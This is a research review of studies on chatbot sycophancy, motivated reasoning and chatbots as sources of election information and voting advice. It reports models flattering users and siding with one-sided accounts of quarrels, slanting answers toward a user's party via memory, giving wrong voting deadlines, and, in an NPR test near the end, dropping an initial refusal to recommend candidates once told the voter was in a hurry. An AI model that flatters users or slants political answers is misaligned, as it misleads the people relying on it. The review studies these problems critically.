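In the chats about real conflicts, participants rated the approving chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality than the disapproving chatbot's. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that participants in other experiments similarly saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

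Cheng and colleagues argue that this preference feeds back into the models. Companies train chatbots partly on users' immediate reactions, so if users like replies that take their side, the next version will take their side more often and earn still better ratings. A company that broke the cycle would risk losing users to a more agreeable competitor, so Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve the problem and call for regulators to require audits before release.

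Their experiments support the first step, that people prefer approval. The rest is plausible, but they didn't train any model on these ratings. Companies also respond to other pressures. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after a public backlash against its flattery, so users notice and dislike at least some levels of sycophancy.

It is also unclear how much of the preference is for agreement and how much is for courtesy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to compare replies telling a Reddit poster she was in the wrong with versions that made the same judgment more receptively, for example by acknowledging her point of view. The receptive versions of Reddit users' comments scored 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. LLM-written replies gained only 0.13 points, perhaps because they were already polite.

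This suggests that a chatbot can criticize people without putting them off. But the raters were reading about somebody else's misconduct, and criticism is much easier to accept when it is aimed at someone else. In Cheng and colleagues' chats about real conflicts, people preferred the approving chatbot even though the disapproving one had also been instructed to be polite and empathic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of everyday tasks, participants similarly rated an "objective" assistant lower for respect than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 versus 4.47 out of 5).

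### Did flattery make anyone's judgment worse?

Cheng and colleagues say that sycophantic AI distorts judgment, but showing this requires knowing how far the participants were actually in the right. For the imagined dilemmas, the standard is the Reddit verdict. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned this standard in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*. According to excerpts in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people behave in real social interactions, where they are often sycophantic themselves. A friend who hears about the Christmas announcement might well tell the man that he meant no harm.

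Cheng and colleagues concede in their published response that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They defend the judgment of strangers as the right comparison for a system that many users regard as neutral, and add that paid online raters gave similar results. This defense is reasonable if the standard is impartiality. Flattery is still inaccurate when friends do it too, and people often want an outsider's view because their friends are partial. A Reddit verdict against the poster also carries some weight, because readers reached it from the poster's own account.

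Still, the verdict comes from one forum with its own, mostly American, norms, and the four imagined dilemmas were ones where GPT-4o disagreed with the forum. In one, a 15-year-old girl tells her mother, in front of relatives, that her aunt is "the one who actually raised me". The girl's father and aunt think she did nothing wrong, and plenty of readers would agree, so a participant who came to feel the same way had not obviously made a mistake.

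The real conflicts that users discussed in the chats came with no verdict on who was right. The researchers deliberately chose situations in which reasonable arguments could support either side, and the chatbot's position was fixed before the chat began. The disapproving chatbot is therefore a poor model of good advice, because it would have condemned even a blameless user, just as the approving chatbot would have excused a user who was at fault.

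The experiment also had no neutral group, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. The one-point gap between the groups could therefore have quite different explanations. If people would have rated themselves at 4 without any advice, flattery accounts for the whole gap. If they would have rated themselves at 5, the approving chatbot changed nothing and the disapproving one lowered their ratings. The experiment shows that people's view of their own conduct depends on which position a chatbot happens to take. That is bad for judgment, much as ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on the trolley problem was, but the experiment doesn't show that the people who felt less in the right were judging better.

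The approving chatbot was at least realistic. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the approving chatbot's than to the disapproving one's. If the effect came mostly from approval, ordinary users in 2025 were experiencing something like it.

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check who later apologized. Their closest measure of behavior was an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. People apologized or admitted fault in 75% of letters after the chatbot disapproved and 50% after it approved. The difference is large, but the instructions for the imagined dilemmas told people to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong", which practically asked them to repeat the chatbot's verdict.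 Apologizing to an imaginary sister-in-law also has no consequences. People often fail to do what they intend, so a half-point drop in willingness to make amends probably means a smaller change in behavior.

Cheng worries that, over time, people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations (Stanford, 2026). Her experiments each lasted a single session and did not test for this.

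### Newer models and attempts to fix them

The models in the *Science* audit date from 2025 or earlier. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four newer ones: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used each model on its consumer website and through the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. They measured how often it validated the user, softened its criticism, accepted the user's framing, or cleared both parties to the same dispute. Averaged over these measures, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 82% of cases on its website and 64% through the developer interface. The rates were 64% and 45% for Claude, 57% and 47% for Gemini, and 61% and 68% for DeepSeek, the only model that was less sycophantic on its website. Audits through the developer interface may therefore understate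 the sycophancy that most users encounter.

These scores are not comparable with the earlier 51%, and they probably overstate the problem, because a model can score badly for being tactful. When Isley and colleagues had an LLM rewrite human comments to be more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic on validation, softened criticism, framing and positivity.

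The test with both parties avoids this difficulty because the model gives only a verdict. It also supplies the other side of the story, which the Reddit audit lacked. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82% of disputes through the developer interface and 43% on its website. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, clearing both 24 points more often on its website. Klem and Peters regard clearing both parties as inconsistent, which is usually but not always right. In one of their examples, a 15-year-old is angry that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. Perhaps neither did anything wrong, but a model that said so would be counted as sycophantic.

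Anthropic's own audit gives a more favorable picture of a more recent model. The audit rated unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). But a chatbot could avoid all of these behaviors and still accept a one-sided account of a quarrel.

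Developers could make a model less sycophantic just by making it harsher, but that would replace one bias with another. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a training method and guards against this by also counting how often the model condemns posters whom the community had cleared. Isley and colleagues found that telling a model to be receptive could make it more deferential. Anchoring it first to its own independent judgment made it more receptive without making it more deferential.

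A model that passes such tests may still not improve its users' judgment. The *Science* experiments compared two biased chatbots, Ibrahim and colleagues gave everyone a flattering chatbot, and Isley and colleagues' raters were not parties to the conflict. A direct trial would randomly assign people in a current conflict to an ordinary chatbot, a less sycophantic one or none, and have independent judges hear both sides. The less sycophantic chatbot should make users more willing to apologize only if they were mostly at fault.

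## Whether a stronger reasoning tool feeds motivated reasoning

People who ask a chatbot about their own quarrels tend to hope for a certain answer, as do people with strong political loyalties. If people reason mostly to defend their side, a better reasoning tool will give them better defenses. A voter who already opposes a rent cap could get ten polished objections to it in a few seconds, more than she would think of on her own. She would then know more about the measure and be harder to persuade, without judging it any more fairly.

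Psychologists were studying a version of this worry before LLMs existed, with mathematical skill in place of AI.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, describe an experiment they ran in 2013 with 1,111 American adults. Participants took a test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and interpreted one small table of invented data. Some participants read that the table came from a trial of a new skin cream. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, who later repeated the experiment, give the numbers:

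| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. It is tempting to compare 223 with 75 and conclude that the cream works, since most users improved. But that ignores the patients who improved without it. It is also tempting to compare 223 with 107, but more than twice as many patients used the cream as went without. The correct comparison is between rates:

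used the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 75% got better

did not use the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 84% got better

So the people who used the cream did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

Other participants saw the same four numbers as data about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, with columns for falling and rising crime. The researchers switched the column headings at random, so the correct answer linked the ban to less crime for some participants and to more crime for others. Liberals would generally welcome the first answer and conservatives the second.

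Across all versions, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. Among roughly the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about the gun ban, and the mistakes followed party lines. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it supported their side than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for partisans with low numeracy.

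Kahan and colleagues propose that people try a shortcut first. If it gives an answer they like, they stop, however good they are at mathematics. If it gives an answer they dislike, they look harder, and only the numerate ones find the mistake. Kahan and colleagues think this is rational in a narrow sense, because one citizen's opinion about gun bans has almost no effect on crime, but she could lose her friends' trust by holding the wrong one. If everyone reasons this way, though, the public can't agree on the facts.

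A chatbot might spread this problem by giving everyone the skills of the most numerate people. But the evidence that skill widens the gap is not very precise, since the 20-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of 16 points.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Most later studies did not find the same pattern. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list six studies that failed to replicate it, three with mixed results, and one independent team that replicated it, in Australia. They count the preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) as mixed, but Yu and Opfer count it as a failure, reporting that it had 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias.

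After earlier studies failed to find the effect, Kahan and a co-author replied that it might appear only in a sample representative of ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. Each of the 2,355 participants saw the original numbers presented as data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

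Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy raised accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the effect of politics was smaller among more numerate participants. Having the correct answer suit their politics raised accuracy by 19 points in the less numerate half and by only 2 points in the more numerate half, though this difference could be due to chance.

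*Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found that people judged evidence in ways that fit their attitudes. It could not determine whether numeracy changed this bias, but more numerate participants were better at telling apart the results of two fictitious studies.

### Reasoning from different starting beliefs

Stagnaro and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation of the original result, that people rely on what they already believe about the topic and not on loyalty to a group. Doing so can be sensible. Suppose a voter thinks there is an 80% chance that a study of gun bans will find that they reduce crime. She glances at the table and gets the answer "more crime", but she knows that her quick readings of such tables are right only 60% of the time. The probability that the table really shows less crime is

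(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

so "less crime" is still her best answer. For a voter who starts with only a 20% expectation of less crime and has the same first impression, the probability is 14%. The two voters should give opposite answers about the same table, although neither is trying to protect anything.

On this account, greater skill should usually bring people closer to agreement. If the first voter's readings were right 90% of the time, the probability of less crime would drop to 31%, and she should accept what she read. The account explains Kahan and colleagues' result only if numerate people also recheck surprising answers more effectively than others do. Rechecking surprising answers is partly sensible too. Most people would check a restaurant bill that was much higher than they expected, but they would probably be less careful with one that was much too low. This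 makes it hard to tell whether surprise or self-interest prompts the checking.

Yu and Opfer found some support for this explanation among 1,000 American adults. Numeracy increased bias when they classified people by what each person had expected the data to show, but not when they classified them by party and ideology. The increase appeared on both the gun ban and skin cream questions. Group loyalty can't explain the skin cream result, because no party has a position on skin cream. But this analysis was unplanned, and, oddly, people were more accurate on the skin cream question when the data contradicted their expectations (61%) than when the data confirmed them (37%).

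Prior beliefs don't seem to explain the whole effect of politics on accuracy. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for participants' earlier beliefs about the topic, an answer that suited their politics still raised accuracy by about 8 points. A better measure of prior beliefs might reduce that figure. People may also have acquired those beliefs through motivated reasoning.

People read political data less accurately when it goes against their side, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that skill generally makes this worse. That is somewhat reassuring about better reasoning tools, but a chatbot can make it easier to avoid an unwelcome answer than mathematical skill does. A person who works out the two rates sees the answer even if she dislikes it, whereas a chatbot user can ask for only one side. The chatbot may also have enough information about her to favour her side without being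 asked.

### One-sided questions

Selective exposure is the habit of seeking out information that agrees with one's views. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) compared conventional web search with search through an LLM-based chatbot and found that people's queries were more biased towards their existing views when they used the chatbot. This happened even when the chatbot was neutral, and adding references to its answers didn't prevent the bias. One possible reason is that people type keywords into a search engine but ask a chatbot whole questions, and it is easier to express an opinion in a question than in keywords.

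How much a slanted question matters also depends on how the model responds. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirming Our Biases?*, without human participants. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, ranging from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and gave each prompt ten times to six models. Every prompt began with an opinion, such as that abortion is totally justified, and ended with a yes-or-no question about it. Half the prompts also told the model to focus on reasons and evidence that either supported or challenged the user's view. Every opinion had a matching set of prompts that stated the opposite opinion.

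A model that ignored the instruction to support or challenge the user would still appear to follow it 50% of the time, because any fixed answer fits one of the two instructions. The actual rates ranged from 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84% for Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen 2.5 scored 75%, so changing "support" to "challenge" reversed its answer in about half of cases, assuming it never did the opposite of the instruction. When the prompt stated an opinion without such an instruction, the models sided with the user between 47% and 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a model that ignored the opinion. There was a small but statistically significant lean towards the user on four topics: climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights and World War II.

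Mentioning an opinion therefore had much less effect than asking for support. This is more reassuring than an earlier result. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) tested five older chatbots on 333 opinions adapted from tweets. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. But the study did not pair each opinion with its exact opposite, so the chatbots might have expressed some of the same views whatever opinion they were given.

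The high rates for explicit instructions need careful interpretation too. Someone preparing for a debate may want arguments for one side, and a model that supplies them is working as intended. Adas and colleagues also made the models answer yes or no, which turned a request for one-sided arguments into a request for a one-sided verdict. The "wrong" answers were not always false, either. When asked about the angles of a triangle, some models discussed curved surfaces, where the angles don't add up to 180 degrees.

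A bigger concern is that, on topics such as abortion, Adas and colleagues found that the models' explanations often drew on arguments for the chosen answer and disregarded opposing ones. A user who asked for support knows, in principle, that she got only one side, but she may forget this once the arguments seem convincing. Setting the models to reason for longer made no systematic difference in the three that allowed it. All six models tested are well behind the best current ones, so the exact rates have probably changed.

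Most real questions probably fall between these two kinds of prompt. A user who asks "Why do rent caps fail?" takes it for granted that they do, without asking the chatbot to support that opinion. Adas and colleagues did not test leading questions like this one, though these may matter most.

### Answers that adapt to the user

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may feed motivated reasoning even without a leading question. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested this on real accounts just before the 2026 midterms. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Most audits instead send questions through the developer interface, where the model has no information about the person asking.

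Participants installed a browser extension that asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. The researchers did not give ChatGPT the political views that participants had reported to them. Two LLMs from different companies then scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to the Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to the Republicans). The researchers did not tell them which answers ChatGPT had given with memory on.

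ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so answers with and without memory would differ somewhat even if memory had no effect. CITP therefore asked everything twice and subtracted the usual difference between two answers without memory from the difference between answers with and without it. The remaining difference was 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved an average of 0.10 SD towards the user's party.

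These shifts are very small, and the analysis is preliminary. ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. CITP found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and thinks the slant came from what the answers emphasized. A user would find that hard to notice, because she sees only her own version and every statement in it could be true. Even with memory off, models can often still see a user's name and general location, so the audit may have missed some personalization.

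Some of this slant may be useful. If a user has often talked about her small factory, an answer about tariffs that starts with the cost of imported parts is more relevant to her and might help her vote in line with her priorities. That is an advantage by the standard of coherence but a drawback by the deliberative standard, because she hears less about the steelworkers whom the same tariffs might protect. The ratings don't distinguish useful emphasis of this kind from other slant.

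The audit also did not test whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. A second experiment in *Generative Echo Chamber?* tested this with chatbots that had a much stronger slant. Compared with users of a neutral chatbot, participants whose chatbot expressed and reinforced their own opinion asked even more one-sided questions and ended up with more polarized opinions. A chatbot that expressed the opposite opinion did little to reduce either problem, although its users wrote more balanced essays afterwards.

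This is the most direct evidence here that an agreeable chatbot can make its users more partisan, but the researchers deliberately gave that chatbot an opinion. A shift of 0.1 points is a much weaker treatment, and nobody knows whether such shifts add up over months of conversations.

### LLMs that return to their first answer

A chatbot's reasoning may be biased towards whatever it thought first, even if the user asks a fair question and the chatbot knows nothing about her. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using a rule from probability theory, which says that a rational reasoner can't predict which way she will change her mind. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain but expects to say 80% after more thought should say 80% now.

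He and colleagues recorded a model's belief at the start of its reasoning and again at the end, both as probabilities. They then fitted a straight line to many such cases:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is zero, the starting belief does not predict the direction of the change, as the rule requires. If it is positive, the model's belief tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. For example, with M at 0.1 and the constant at −0.05, a model that starts at 80% ends at 83% on average, and one that starts at 20% ends at 17%.

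He and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 on forecasting questions, on debates from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper. The drift towards the starting belief was widespread, and occurred even with prompts that encouraged critical thinking. Greater drift went with less accurate forecasts. If the models had only started out too cautious and then become properly confident, their forecasts should have become more accurate.

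This looks like human confirmation bias but probably has a different cause. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten LLMs the materials from four political experiments with 8,558 people. In one of the original experiments, people moved closer to their party's position on an energy law after hearing that they would have to justify their party affiliation. The LLMs' answers did not closely follow the human pattern in any of the four experiments, and several models declined to answer so often that the researchers had to leave them out of some comparisons. The mismatch isn't surprising, because an LLM without an assigned identity has no party to be loyal to. Pate and colleagues cite other studies in which LLMs showed something like motivated reasoning after researchers gave them a political identity.

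An LLM can therefore defend its first answer without having any stake in it. If a user's leading question supplies that answer, the model's later reasoning might make the user's opinion look better supported than it is. That would fit the finding that longer reasoning did not make models less compliant. But He and colleagues measured drift from the model's own starting point, not from a user's, and they did not test whether the reasoning persuaded anyone.

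### Help with the arithmetic

Studies of simpler aids suggest that help can also make partisans more accurate. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) showed participants a similar table twice, the second time with help. The table was about whether more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism. In the first experiment, with 974 people in the UK, a paragraph that explained the calculation and worked out the percentages reduced political bias only slightly. In the second, putting the percentages into the table itself reduced the bias substantially.

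Yu and Opfer drew each row of their table as a line divided into two colors, which makes the rates easy to compare. Accuracy rose from 43% with the table to 56% with the lines, although the lines helped no more on gun control than on skin cream. People who had seen the lines first also did better on the table afterwards (50%). They might have retained the skill, but the data were the same, so they may have remembered their answer.

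None of these aids was a chatbot, but a chatbot can easily do the same job. It would probably help a voter who pasted in the gun-ban table and asked what it showed, but someone who asked only for the best evidence that gun bans fail might never see the two rates side by side.

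## Chatbots as a source of political information and voting advice

Voters are more likely to want a chatbot to tell them what a party plans to do about rents, or how late they can register, than to interpret a table of crime figures. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. Of the chatbot users, 32% had used one to look into current affairs or political issues before the election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The 13% figure may be slightly too high, since only 9% of respondents named chatbots when asked about their sources of political information, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search.

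### Learning from a chatbot and from a search engine

The researchers, many of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also ran randomized trials with 2,858 people to test whether chatbots leave users better informed. In the first trial, 1,147 participants rated how much they agreed with true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated all the claims again. The other two topics showed how much ratings change without research.

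After doing research, people believed true claims more and false claims less, whether they used a chatbot or search. The gap in belief between true and false claims widened by 0.26 on the paper's scale, and the tools differed by only 0.02. Chatbot users were also slightly quicker, taking about 18 minutes instead of 20. But the paper's title is a bit too confident. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences between the tools below 0.05 as negligible, and their data can't rule out larger ones. The plausible range runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so people might have learned roughly a third less from chatbots than from search, or half more.

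Another 1,711 people used GPT-4o, some of them a version with hidden instructions to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. These instructions made no detectable difference to what people learned. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. The result is reassuring about misinformation but less informative about persuasion, because a chatbot that pushed half its users towards a view and half away from it could move nearly everyone without changing the average. Testing for persuasion requires measuring movement towards the side the chatbot argued for, as experiments with chatbots built to change minds do.

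The chatbots would have looked much more impressive without the search group for comparison. Suppose voters score 50% on a quiz with no help, 70% after using a search engine and 71% after using a chatbot. The chatbot raises scores by 21 points compared with no help, but by only one point compared with search. A voter curious enough to ask a chatbot about a rent cap would probably have searched the web otherwise, so one point is the better estimate of the chatbot's benefit to her. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found a similar pattern when Americans researched crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but mostly not substantially more than Google users.

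Comparing chatbots with no information source still matters for voters who would otherwise never look anything up. If chatbots get these people to seek information, they could raise public knowledge even if they are no better than search. These trials can't show whether that happens, because the researchers told participants to look up information.

Google now shows AI-written answers alongside its links, which is making chatbots and search harder to separate. In a poll of 1,892 registered American voters for Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. Caucus AI expected many more to come across AI answers through Google.

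### BallotBot and the official voter guide

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a chatbot with a stronger alternative, California's official voter guide. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 Californians and assigned each to one of three propositions on the November ballot: raising the minimum wage, letting cities expand rent control, or increasing penalties for some drug and theft crimes. About half the participants read the relevant pages of the guide on screen. The rest used BallotBot, which ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and drew its answers from the same guide. The two groups therefore had the same information and differed only in how they accessed it.

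Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with their source open and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. On basic questions, whose answers were in the first page or two of the guide, both groups got about 82% right. On in-depth questions, whose answers came later in the guide, BallotBot users got 89% right and guide readers 76%. BallotBot users also took about 7 seconds less on each in-depth question.

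This is a real advantage because few voters finish a 144-page guide. But the quiz was close to a test of looking things up, since about a third of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that participants had pasted in. Voters at home have to work out for themselves which questions to ask.

Ash and colleagues also report that BallotBot reduced overconfidence, which they define as being sure of a wrong answer, from about 25% to 11% on in-depth questions. But wrong answers fell by about as much, from 24% to 11%, and average confidence didn't change. Overconfidence could have fallen just because people made fewer mistakes, so the figures don't show that BallotBot made anyone better at recognizing the limits of their knowledge.

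When participants had the chance to look into a question of their own, BallotBot users spent 45 seconds on it, compared with 25 for guide readers, but were no more likely to find the answer. BallotBot users were more likely to click through to another proposition at the end, though only 12% did, compared with 7% of guide readers.

About a week later, 1,169 of the participants took another quiz without either source. Both groups scored about 66%, and the true difference is unlikely to exceed four points either way. On retained skill, then, BallotBot did no better than the guide. Participants also explained how they intended to vote, and GPT-4 rated the reasoning in these explanations on a ten-point scale. The BallotBot group averaged 0.17 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

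People who went back to BallotBot during the week did better on the quiz than other BallotBot users, while those who went back to the guide wrote better explanations than other guide readers. Ash and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may help people answer questions about a policy without helping them argue well about it. But people chose whether to go back, and those who did may have done better anyway because they were more interested.

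BallotBot did not clearly change turnout or votes. Its users were 9 percentage points more likely to report voting for rent control, but that comparison included only 218 people, so the margin of error is about 13 points. The trial could have missed an effect large enough to decide a close referendum.

The quiz scores in all these trials measure accuracy, not how well a voter weighs the interests of current tenants against those of people who need new homes. The explanations come closer to measuring whether voters respond to reasons, but a good explanation might also be a fluent defense of a vote already decided. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes a more ambitious study of CivicChats, a chatbot with a "reflective mode" that asks users which values drive their reaction to a ballot measure and what would change their view. This resembles the Socratic assistant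 that Lara and Deckers proposed. The team plans to compare the chatbot with non-chatbot sources on how well voters understand a measure's tradeoffs and how well they justify their positions.

### How an application matches voters to parties

Many voters want advice on how to vote as well as facts. In countries with many parties, they can already get such advice from a voting advice application, a questionnaire that compares a voter's answers with those of parties or candidates. *Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62% of eligible Danes used one before the 2022 election. In experiments during the 2024 British election, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that using one of these applications shifted party preferences in line with the advice and affected votes.

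The application that Knudsen and colleagues studied turns "strongly agree" into 2, "agree" into 1, "disagree" into −1 and "strongly disagree" into −2. It then adds up the differences between the voter's numbers and each candidate's, and recommends the candidate with the smallest total. Here is a made-up example with three statements and two parties:

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
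| Cap rent increases | Agree (1) | Strongly agree (2) | Agree (1) |
| Raise the minimum wage | Agree (1) | Strongly agree (2) | Disagree (−1) |
| Lengthen sentences for theft | Agree (1) | Strongly agree (2) | Disagree (−1) |

distance to Party A = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

distance to Party B = 0 + 2 + 2 = 4

The application recommends Party A. But the numbers assume that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is as large as the step from neutral to "agree", and nobody knows whether voters see it that way. Suppose the designers make the outer step twice as large, so that "strongly agree" counts as 3:

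distance to Party A = 2 + 2 + 2 = 6

distance to Party B = 0 + 2 + 2 = 4

Now the application recommends Party B, although the voter hasn't changed her mind and Party B opposes her on two of the three statements. Which recommendation is better depends on whether she objects more to a party that goes too far or to one that goes the wrong way. An application could ask her, but applications usually use a formula with an answer already built in.

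Knudsen and colleagues made the same change to the real application, using the 29 questions from Denmark's 2026 election and 10,000 simulated voters. The top candidate changed for 37.7% of these voters and the top party for 21.9%. The researchers had no access to real users' answers, so they simulated voters by randomly altering candidates' answers. Ordinary voters are probably less consistent than politicians, and the true rates could be higher or lower.

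### Asking an LLM whom to vote for

A chatbot could give the same sort of advice without a questionnaire. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, argue that this could help people who tend not to use voting advice applications, whose typical users are young, well educated and already interested in politics. They took survey answers about taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, without saying how anyone had voted, and asked it to recommend a party for each person.

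Atkinson and Saproza scored the recommendations by congruence, or how closely a party's positions match the voter's. Each voter had placed herself on a scale from 1 to 11 on each issue and rated its importance to her from 1 to 5. Experts had placed the parties on similar scales. The formula is

congruence = −(sum over issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

A perfect match scores 0. A party two points away from the voter on an issue of importance 5 loses 10 points.

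For just over half of the voters, Gemini recommended a party with higher congruence than the one they had voted for. It recommended the same party for about a third and a worse match for 12%. The average gain in congruence was 7.84, equivalent to moving about one and a half points closer on an issue of the greatest importance. Voters with little interest in politics or little formal education gained most.

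Half the electorate did not necessarily vote badly, though, because the measure covers only three issues. A formula that always chose the party with the highest congruence could never score worse than the actual vote, and it would seem to improve the vote of anyone who had other reasons. A German might vote for the Social Democrats because of pensions or Ukraine, or because she trusts their candidate. She might also agree with a party on all three issues and still think it incompetent or a danger to democracy. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that voters have many such reasons and describe their result as a proof of concept.

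Congruence is a narrow measure of coherence. It compares a person's vote with the preferences she reported, whether or not she had thought about them. If she wants a rent cap only because she wrongly believes it would apply to every building, an adviser that points her to the strongest supporter of rent caps raises her congruence without correcting her mistake. A low score might also mean that she should reconsider her preferences rather than her vote.

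Gemini's recommendations also leaned toward the AfD, a far-right party. It recommended the AfD to 29% of the sample, whereas the congruence formula matched about 20% with the party and 15% had actually voted for it. Most of the extra recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with other right-wing parties. Gemini hardly ever recommended the left-wing party Die Linke. Its training data may have included more text about the AfD, or it may have placed the parties differently than the experts did, but Atkinson and Saproza could not determine the cause.

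Overall, Gemini disagreed with the formula for 32% of voters. Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes, since in the Danish study changing only the spacing changed the top party for more than a fifth of simulated voters. But anyone who knows a formula can work out why it produced a recommendation and argue that the spacing is wrong, which nobody can do with Gemini's advice.

There is less evidence on how such advice affects real voters. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some used an AI guide based on nonpartisan data from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, and they reported a closer fit between their policy preferences and their chosen candidates than a comparison group did.

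### Wrong deadlines

Before the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search answers. The test used questions that Google's autocomplete suggests to people who start typing about an election. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions got no usable answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

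McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* and asked the companies to respond. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit answered that its comparison had found similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

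NPR also asked five chatbots for help choosing candidates in New York, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five declined at first. When NPR added that the voter was in a hurry, all but Gemini soon gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said its lists reflected the criteria in NPR's prompts, and that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. Both points are fair, but real voters may well be in a hurry too.

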